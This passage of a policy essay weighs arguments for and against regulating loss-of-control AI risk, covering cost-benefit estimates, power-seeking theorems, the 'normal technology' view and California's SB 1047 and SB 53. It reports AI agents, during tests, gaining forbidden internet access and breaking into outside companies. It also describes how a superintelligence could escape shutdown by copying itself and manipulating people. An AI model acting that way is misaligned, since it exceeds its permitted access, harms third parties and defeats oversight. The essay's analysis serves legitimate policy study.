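Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about 65% of runs it was at least 1%, which Gilson translates into more than $310 billion a year. In a third of runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the baseline case, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is 0.1%.

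These figures deserve some suspicion because the March 2025 draft appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating the cost. By Jones's own estimate, removing all the removable risk in the baseline case would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. The recommended programme would remove only two thirds of that risk, yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's GDP, about four times the value of the benefit. If the draft does make this error, the baseline recommendation should be to spend nothing, since even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety.

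That would not make safety spending a waste. The assumption that $31 trillion would eliminate only half of the removable risk is a guess, and the first few billion dollars might do far more good than it implies. Jones's basic point also holds, because people would pay a great deal to remove a 1% risk of everybody dying, if anyone knew how. But a government can't use the estimate to decide how much to spend.

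### When waiting is better

A measure can be worth its cost and still be worth postponing, because evidence may turn up that makes it unnecessary. Let q be the chance that the danger proves real, and h the chance that disaster comes before the evidence. To a first approximation, acting now beats waiting if

C × (1 − q) < r × h × L

The left side is what a government can expect to save by waiting, because it never has to pay for the measure if the danger proves unreal. The right side is what it can expect to lose by waiting, because a measure adopted after a disaster can't prevent it. If the danger is real and the evidence comes before the disaster, the government pays for the measure then and gets the same protection.

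If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, waiting to adopt a $400 billion measure saves $360 billion on average. If the measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and L is the same as before, acting now is better when the chance of disaster coming first is above roughly one in 930. For a reporting law that cost $1 billion and removed only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold would be about one in 3,700. Cheap measures can therefore be worth taking early even if they reduce the risk by much less.

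By waiting, people may learn which measures work, an advantage the rule leaves out. An engineer writing as prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, worries that rules based on speculative harms entrench wrong assumptions, protect established companies and obstruct the experiments needed to understand the risk. The alternative is to watch closely, detect harm early and step in fast. This is a good policy if h is small, but it fails if the first clear harm is too severe to recover from or if governments cannot step in as fast as they hope.

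Winter and Bullock think governments are slow because it takes years to hire people who understand the technology, give them legal powers and set up ways for them to get information, which is hard to speed up in a crisis. The government has to respond before the disaster happens, and its response comes some time after the evidence. A realistic h has to include that delay.

### Irreversibility and keeping options open

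When people can undo a mistake, they lose only what it harms before they correct it, but an irreversible mistake also takes away every later chance to choose, even once they have learned more. Economists call the value of being able to decide later, with better information, option value. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whom Jones cites, found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when the harm it does is irreversible.

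Regulation can also be hard to undo, so option value does not automatically favour it. Agencies rarely abolish themselves, and a company that closes because of a bad rule does not reopen when the legislature repeals the rule. But people would survive a bad rule and could change it, which may not be true of runaway AI.

Winter and Bullock therefore recommend preparing to regulate before deciding how strictly. They want governments to require reports from frontier developers, protect employees who report dangers, share information with allies, and build the capacity to test models before release. They would let officials update legal definitions faster than amending a statute would allow, and they want voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft. They would leave strict limits on development for later, when the need may be clearer.

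They expect the burden on companies to be negligible and most of the cost to fall on taxpayers. That is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for mandatory testing, which could delay a release. They also overstate their case in writing that virtually anything that marginally improves the odds is worth its cost. On the figures above, a measure that improves the odds by one in a billion is worth about $3 million, so it would not be justified if it cost more than that.

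If dangerous AI is only a year or so away, a government that keeps its options open by building capacity may use up the time it had left to act. Most people who want a pause now believe that.

### Tiny probabilities and failed prophecies

If a large enough loss can make up for a small probability, anyone can justify any demand by inventing a bigger disaster. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises the victim an astronomical reward in exchange for a wallet. A victim who decides by multiplying the reward by the tiny chance that the mugger is honest will hand over the wallet.

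Price thinks this is a fair objection to the principle in general, but not to its use here, because AI researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny. He adds that experts in any field often have to turn rough judgements into numbers, and that nobody ran large statistical trials on the shuttle's seals either.

This answers only part of the objection. Even if p is 5%, r, the chance that a particular law makes the difference, might be one in a million, and the law's supporters could still multiply that by the value of every human life. A tiny r should therefore be treated with as much suspicion as a tiny p. Supporters of a costly law should be able to explain how it would stop a dangerous system and show that the money would not do more against pandemics or nuclear war. They should also count the small chances that the law makes things worse, which are as easy to invent as the small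 chances that it helps.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that earlier panics all proved wrong. In 1964, for example, the *New Republic* announced an age of famine, but obesity became widespread instead. This record is a reason to put the probability of catastrophe lower than a frightened expert would, but it can't justify putting it at zero, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction. Covid-19 is also an odd example for CSIS to include. A pundit warned in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. CSIS counts 7 million deaths over three years, so the prediction was too high, but a government that had prepared for it would have been better able to handle Covid-19.

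### The victims of precaution

Covid has also become an argument against precaution. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, warns against rushed regulation and would rely mainly on existing law, with modifications. Lind thinks general AI laws wrongly treat AI as one technology, when it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence. *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, from the Brownstone Institute, a think tank founded in opposition to Covid lockdowns, argues that institutions reward overconfidence during a scare and rarely give up extraordinary powers afterwards.

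Precaution can also lead to deaths. In earlier work, Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. The acceptable risk was surprisingly high if AI also reduced mortality, because dying before a cure arrives is as great a loss to a person as dying in an extinction. A calculation that values the lives precaution might save therefore also has to value the lives lost to delay. Suppose a one-year delay in AI development postponed treatments that would have saved 50,000 Americans. Valuing each life at $10 million would add $500 billion to C.

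However, that earlier model was about whether to deploy the technology at a given level of risk. An extension of it, *'The AI Dilemma'*, allows for economic growth without advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. It also covers pausing deployment to work on safety. If a delay makes AI safer, people may get most of the cures later with less danger. But if nobody learns anything during the delay, some people will die waiting for cures and AI will be no safer.

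Existing law, which Lind prefers to rely on, works well for harms that courts can put right. Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and whom Lind cites in support, noted that law enforcers can already charge companies that release dangerous products. But Khan also wanted new efforts alongside the old laws. Prosecution mostly comes after the damage, and it can't remedy a disaster that destroys the courts or causes more damage than the guilty company can pay for. Existing law can deter a company from taking risks it understands, but it is less effective when the company sincerely believes its model is safe.

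### Whether AI would seek power at all

All of this assumes that p is high enough to take seriously. Much of the case for a high p rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power and resources. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of this claim have shown much less than they need to.

Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue power, and that they would pursue it to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity if they succeed. The argument for catastrophe requires the third claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

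A misaligned AI is not necessarily dangerous. Nobody would need to fear one that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To be dangerous in the way the argument requires, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything. Thorstad doubts that training would go that wrong in systems that understand human morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

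Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. In a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They define a state's power, roughly, as the value of the best plan available from it, averaged over all the rewards the agent might have. They then compare states by shuffling the rewards. For example, suppose a robot can switch itself off for good or stay in one of three rooms. If four different rewards are assigned to these outcomes at random, "off" gets the best one only a quarter of the time. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that states with more options have at least as much power under most shuffles, and they infer that most agents would avoid shutdown.

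Thorstad has three objections:

- Avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense, but their theorems do not show it.
- A designer could replace the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, which Thorstad calls Dreamland. By the same counting, most agents would now choose to go there and count sheep. Either the problem has an easy fix, or counting states says little about what an agent would do.
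- Training does not shuffle rewards at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the street than to help her, so most shuffles of a person's values would favour some crime. It doesn't follow that a decent person only narrowly escaped being a criminal.

The last objection seems to me the most damaging to the theorems.

Developers choose what they reward, so the goals that real training produces matter much more than the share of all conceivable goals that would lead an AI to seek power.

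Evidence about real training is less comforting than GPT-4o's answer. One of OpenAI's agents continued the July attack after writing that it should not harm real infrastructure. A model can give the right answer to a moral question and still act differently during a task. But those agents were pursuing test scores, and nothing they did comes close to the pursuit of power over humanity that Thorstad says the argument requires.

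Thorstad's critique should lower p for anyone who relied on the theorems, but not to zero. Failing to prove that AI would seek power doesn't prove that it wouldn't, and some disasters, such as a malfunction in a weapons system, don't involve seeking power. Someone persuaded to cut p from 1% to 0.01% would still value a law that removed a tenth of the risk at $33.5 billion, which is easily enough to justify reporting and testing but probably not a long pause.

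### Whether people could step in later

Another reason for calm is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI before it could do its worst. The psychologist Steven Pinker put this briefly in 2019, when his advice on a malevolent and tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one". He still distinguishes AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Others have pointed out that an AI would depend on people for electricity and chips, and so would have reason to keep them alive. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice if an AI tried to wipe them out, and then turn the computers off. He has since become more worried, mainly about misuse.

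Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out formally. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints:

- people decide to build it;
- they give up control of the resources it needs;
- they fully automate the economy;
- they give it access to weapons of mass destruction;
- they fail to shut it down when it becomes a threat.

People can intervene at each checkpoint, so they are able to prevent the disaster.

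Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists are nearly useless. It could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems, and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. They are more hopeful about the earlier decision whether to build it, but people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. New abilities often surprise developers, and no laboratory joined the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter.

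Their answer is convincing for a superintelligence, partly because they define it as better than people at nearly everything, including escape. It is weaker for the less capable systems that Amodei worries about, which might well need human help to keep running. People did switch off OpenAI's agents in July. The evidence on Schmidt's question about noticing is mixed, since two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-in when Anthropic contacted them.

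Having several checkpoints also helps less if one cause can defeat them all. The commercial pressure that leads a company to build a dangerous system could also lead it to connect the system to everything and put off shutting it down. If each of the five checkpoints failed one time in ten, independently, all five would fail once in 100,000 times. But if there is a 1% chance of pressure strong enough to defeat all five, the risk is about 1%, however many checkpoints there are.

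The argument also gives little support to people who want regulators to leave the danger alone. An opportunity to intervene is useful only if someone knows it has arrived and has the authority to act. At present, that is usually the company building the system, which also has the strongest reasons to continue.

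## The argument for dealing with present harms first

Regulators have limited staff, money and political support, so even people who think runaway AI is a real danger may want them to address other harms first. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made this case in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a response to the one-sentence statement on extinction. They accepted that a future AI might go rogue, but argued that a global priority had to be urgent as well as important, and that other risks from AI were much more urgent.

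The full case rests on four claims: present harms are certain, regulators know how to deal with them, governing people is enough because people are responsible for every harm, and there is time to deal with runaway AI later. Some of these claims have held up better than others.

### Harms that people can already count

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool that the health-records company Epic developed to predict sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Investigators could identify the patients affected, measure the error rate and find a cause, none of which is possible for an AI takeover that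 hasn't happened.

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) ranks risks by whether they are "observable" or "speculative", and rates how tractable each one is.

| Risk | Evidence | Tractability | Current impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | Documented | High | Over 300 million jobs at risk |
| Amplified bias | Measured | Medium | "Epistemic degradation" in 95% of generative AI deployments |
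| Concentration of power | Quantified | Low | Four firms control 90% of computing power |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Hypothetical | Near zero | None observed |
| Recursive self-improvement | Unobserved | Currently intractable | None observed |

El Louadi wants governments to shift their attention from the last two risks to the first three. But the ranking is based only on current impact, not on how bad each outcome could become. A catastrophe that hasn't happened has no current impact, so extinction would rank last however likely it was.

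Some of the "observable" risks are also predictions. "Jobs at risk", for example, is a forecast of job losses, not a count of them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On jobs, as on extinction, the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. Guests on one podcast may not represent everyone in the debate, but a government that acts before jobs disappear is still acting on a prediction.

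The judgement "none observed" dates from November 2025. El Louadi counts everyday alignment difficulties as observable and highly tractable. In the summer of 2026 such difficulties led to break-ins at outside companies, so at least part of the feared risk from runaway AI is now observable.

El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical that one is coming. By Bayes' rule, an observation multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by

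P(observation if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(observation if it is false)

I. J. Good predicted that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an intelligence explosion. For nearly all of the sixty years since, no machine came close to that ability, so people should have expected no explosion whether he was right or wrong. The long wait is therefore very little evidence about his prediction.

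Recent years are more informative. El Louadi points out that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach it. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that progress is not slowing, although the estimate has a wide range.

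Certainty strengthens the case for dealing with present harms. In the cost-benefit rule p × r × L > C, a harm that is already happening has a p of 1, and regulators can often estimate r from experience. That can justify a lot of spending on present harms, but L still matters.

### Rules that regulators can check

Regulators learn by writing a rule, seeing whether harm falls, and revising it. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which stop trading in an emergency. With self-driving cars, officials set standards, gathered evidence and kept the power to revoke licences. Cruise deployed its cars aggressively and lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is a large part of why it fell behind the more cautious Waymo.

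Regulators can't learn from rules for a system that doesn't exist. El Louadi thinks nobody can design such rules. Lazar and colleagues add that a society unwilling to do the hard work on current AI has little reason to trust itself with future systems. The argument is especially strong for governments with no frontier developers to regulate. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) consider wider adoption and its consequences the more immediate concern for India.

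However, present harms are not always tractable. El Louadi rates concentration of power low on tractability, though it is one of the paper's main concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor offer social media as another example. Critics have blamed recommendation algorithms for many social problems, but researchers still dispute how much harm they cause, and regulators have been slow to act. After a car crash, by contrast, it is fairly easy to tell whether the car failed.

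Laws on present harms can also be too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against labelling whole fields, such as insurance or hiring, as "high-risk", because the label would then cover software that only reads scanned forms as well as software that decides people's claims.

Some rules against loss of control have become easy to check. An inspector could find out in an afternoon whether a developer runs monitoring software on its agents during tests, which OpenAI was not doing in July. Finding out whether a news feed has weakened democracy would take far longer. The objection still applies to rules for a future system that could deceive its inspectors, since no regulator has practised inspecting one.

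### Whether governing people is enough

Lazar and colleagues argued that whatever harm a rogue AI might do, a "rogue human" with AI's help was far more likely to do it first. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, similarly worries more about people using AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the general version as the Argument from Human Frailty. Frailty here covers every kind of human limitation, including ignorance, bias, recklessness and malice, in the people who design, use or regulate AI. The argument has four premises:

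1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway.
4. If people can reduce the risk by doing something they should do anyway, they have little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

It follows that there is little need for such spending.

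The summer's break-ins fit the first premise well, since they involved missed warnings and a misconfigured test environment. But a condition can be necessary for a harm without being a good place to intervene, as with oxygen in a forest fire.

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that the first premise is true in any useful sense. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together, or an AI might make the crucial advance. Defenders of the premise can reply that failing to coordinate, or leaving research to an AI, is also a human frailty. But then every technological harm comes from human frailty, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do.

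The fourth premise fails on more practical grounds, because people need to study how AI could escape control to find out which weaknesses matter. A company won't think to monitor its tests for attacks on outsiders unless somebody has considered that a model might launch one. The argument also doesn't rule out a government working on both problems.

Some frailties may also be impossible to fix in time. Swoboda and colleagues note that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. People who can't agree on whether a risk exists may not manage it well, and they would have only one chance to prevent extinction. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but these objections don't depend on the institute's views.

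The claim that many serious AI risks would shrink if people dealt with familiar human failings still stands. It is a good argument for regulation, but not for dealing with present harms before runaway AI. A duty to report dangerous behaviour or allow outside tests falls on a company and its employees, just as a duty not to discriminate does.

### How much time there is

The case for dealing with present harms before runaway AI depends heavily on runaway AI being far away. In 2023, Lazar and colleagues thought most signatories of the extinction statement believed runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would take a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once.

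That was a reasonable challenge, but fewer insiders now think the danger is remote. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%. Such estimates contradict the assumption that even the people most worried about the danger expect a long wait, though they don't show that it is near. Lazar and colleagues never wanted governments to ignore extreme risks. They endorsed the precautionary principle and wanted institutions that could handle new dangers as people learned more about them.

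In its July 2025 article, Brookings similarly recommended that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on urgent risks, partly because resources were shrinking, while recognising that they would eventually need protection against highly capable AI. The article cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. But the question did not cover when general intelligence might arrive, and AI companies do more than make the same systems larger. The article's other main argument, that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, no longer holds.

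The earlier article had welcomed governments' turn away from existential risk. In September 2026, Brookings' *Is the AI existential threat real* instead asked scholars from across the institution which regulatory actions were necessary to prevent AI's risks. But a Brookings podcast from the same month, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), still asked whether existential fears were overshadowing immediate threats.

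Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* departs furthest from the 2025 advice. Its recommendation to start with "material" risks that people can clearly describe and measure resembles the case for present harms, but it limits the first standards to cybersecurity, biological risks and loss of control, leaving out jobs, market power and democracy. The paper shows that a preference for measurable risks no longer leads everyone to put present harms first, though it doesn't mark a change in institutional policy, because Brookings publishes its authors' own views.

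### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" makes the most developed case that there is time to deal with present harms first. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change society profoundly, but over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes several stages between a discovery and its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt those products, and organisations, laws and habits change around them. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted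 for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because developers could not safely let them learn from mistakes on public roads.

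Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same gradual process to protect people from misalignment. Organisations try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible and it tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of something important. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may grow indefinitely, but they want to limit its power through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the security principle of "least privilege", which gives a system only the access its task requires. They treat deception by models as an engineering problem and think AI can help to detect it.

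Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the question. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation won't reveal whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, job losses, concentrated power and democratic decline become "far more important" than the catastrophic risks.

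"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. It opposes nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It argues that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread, and that relying on a few suppliers would concentrate the market and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. Against AI-written phishing emails, for example, it favours improving email filters and browser security over trying to build a model that can't write a deceptive email.

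They also object on principle to restricting people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell points out that this argument does not apply to laws against harms that AI is already causing, such as deepfakes. Someone could therefore accept the whole essay and still want strict rules for AI.

The asteroid is a poor example for arguing that speculative risks deserve less attention. A 2% chance of impact was a good reason to keep measuring, and would have been a good reason to prepare if the estimated risk had risen. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, rejects both setting such risks aside and not preparing for dangers that aren't immediate enough. Another reply, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually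 at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

### How the argument fared in 2026

AI capabilities rose very fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the agents' work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Narayanan and Kapoor had rightly complained that exams are a poor measure of professional work, but this test uses work that clients had paid for.

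They had already argued in September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that such a jump should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly. The speed of adoption is therefore a better test of their view than a new breakthrough.

Outside the AI industry, adoption in risky settings still looks much as they predicted. Utah began letting an AI issue new acne prescriptions in October 2026, but Becker's Hospital Review reported that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, and that checks loosen only in stages. Fortune reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week by November, when California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure.

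Economy-wide figures also give the theory some support. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that growth was average and American unemployment was below 5%. It is less clear whether this will last. The economist Daron Acemoglu, a noted sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within the next decade. That would be slower than some forecasts, though still fast compared with electrification.

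AI companies have adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. Their engineers build the tools, use them the same day and need no outside permission, and AI now writes most of their code. This matters because recursive self-improvement requires adoption only in a few laboratories, not in hospitals or factories. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the field was nowhere near such self-improvement, a view that now looks much less certain. But they also said self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't remove obstacles in the outside world.

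The July break-in is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while they develop it. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, before anyone had to decide whether to trust them with an important job. An organisation can't protect itself by introducing AI slowly if the AI attacking it belongs to somebody else. But the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might well have stopped the attack. The agents got internet access they were not supposed to have, and OpenAI thinks its monitoring software would have raised the alarm in time if it had been running.

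In the May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede some of this for deliberate misuse, since an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They expect a difficult transition in which poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also call governments' efforts at resilience "underwhelming", and blame a political system that struggles to pass laws, fund programmes and coordinate agencies.

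They still prefer resilience, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can delay the spread of new capabilities by only a few months. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Testing models before release ranks low on that scale, and they think it could give defenders time to prepare. So their disagreement with people who fear runaway AI is mostly about licences and bans.

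Slow adoption and safety are separate questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can consistently accept their economic argument without accepting their argument about control. The evidence from 2026 supports the first argument much better than the second. Resilience protects people only once somebody has paid for it, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this has mostly not happened. Their original essay advised governments to be ready to change course if AI's trajectory changed. They have also written that if their view is wrong, it will probably be wrong "wholesale", so a government that relies on it needs to watch laboratories as closely as it watches the labour market.

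## How laws and official agreements use the fear of losing control

To turn the fear of runaway AI into a rule, a government has to define the harm, decide which companies the rule covers, tell them what to do, and give someone the power to enforce it. Most official statements about loss of control do only part of this, so a document can sound alarming without requiring any company to do anything.

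### What governments and companies promised at the summits

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the 2023 summit at Bletchley. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models and gave "unintended issues of control" as one possible cause, but it did not require companies to do anything.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company for breaking its promise, though the commitment as written was stricter than most of the laws that followed.

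Official interest then moved away from existential risk. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers ruled out work on bias and free speech, but the institute kept testing whether models would act outside human control, as it did with Claude Mythos 5. In June 2025, the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

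New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, under the headings people, planet and progress. Safety was one of seven themes, alongside skills, inclusion and access to computing power. That agenda was much closer to what critics of the focus on existential risk had asked for, but it was no more binding on companies than the Bletchley summit's.

### California's first attempt

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined "critical harm" to include mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that such a model had goals of its own, only that it did the damage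 without much supervision. The definition also covered other grave harms of similar severity.

The bill covered any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train. Lawyers call this kind of cutoff a compute threshold. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, which is why developers use many thousands of chips at once.

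The bill would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut everything down promptly. Before releasing the model, they would have had to test whether it could cause a critical harm, and the bill would have banned release if the risk was "unreasonable". Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to identify customers who bought enough to train a covered model.

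If a violation caused harm or threatened public safety, the attorney general could have sued for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

The shutdown duty was a weaker safeguard than it sounds because it applied only to copies of the model that the developer controlled. It would not have covered copies on someone else's servers, even if a runaway model had put them there itself, which is the case people fear most.

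Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to using a model's size to decide whether to regulate it. He argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. Newsom contrasted the bill with more than a dozen others on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. The current risks he listed included threats to democracy, deepfakes and disruption in the workforce.

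Newsom was right that a system's size is a crude measure of its danger. But judging systems by where people deploy them, as he preferred, would have missed the July 2026 break-in, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

### The law California passed instead

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The state senate passed Senate Bill 53 by 37 votes to none, and Newsom signed the final version exactly a year after the veto. *California's SB 53*, from the privacy think tank FPF, notes that he called the law a blueprint for other states. The law took effect in January 2026.

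SB 53 brings in loss of control by name. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
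- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The network of hijacked computers that Amodei fears would clearly count, but gradual disempowerment would not, because it does not happen in a single incident. A million lost jobs or a manipulated election would not count either, because neither is a death, an injury or damage to property.

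The law keeps the old threshold of 10^26 operations, despite Newsom's objection, but adds a revenue threshold. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model has to publish little more than its website, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and must not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the clause on fines mentions only large developers.

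A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model it uses internally evades oversight. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. Employees whose job is to assess these risks are protected from retaliation if they report dangers to the authorities. SB 1047 would have protected every employee, as well as contractors.

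Companies promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and SB 53 in effect makes that promise a legal duty. The law doesn't require the framework to include a rule for when a company must stop. If a company writes such a rule, the law requires the company to follow it, but the company can change the rule if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

Only the attorney general can sue for a breach of SB 53, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can be fined, and a far smaller share for the largest. SB 53 also dropped the yearly audit. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would therefore depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

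### Whether the July break-in would count

On a plain reading of these definitions, SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report its break-in at Hugging Face.

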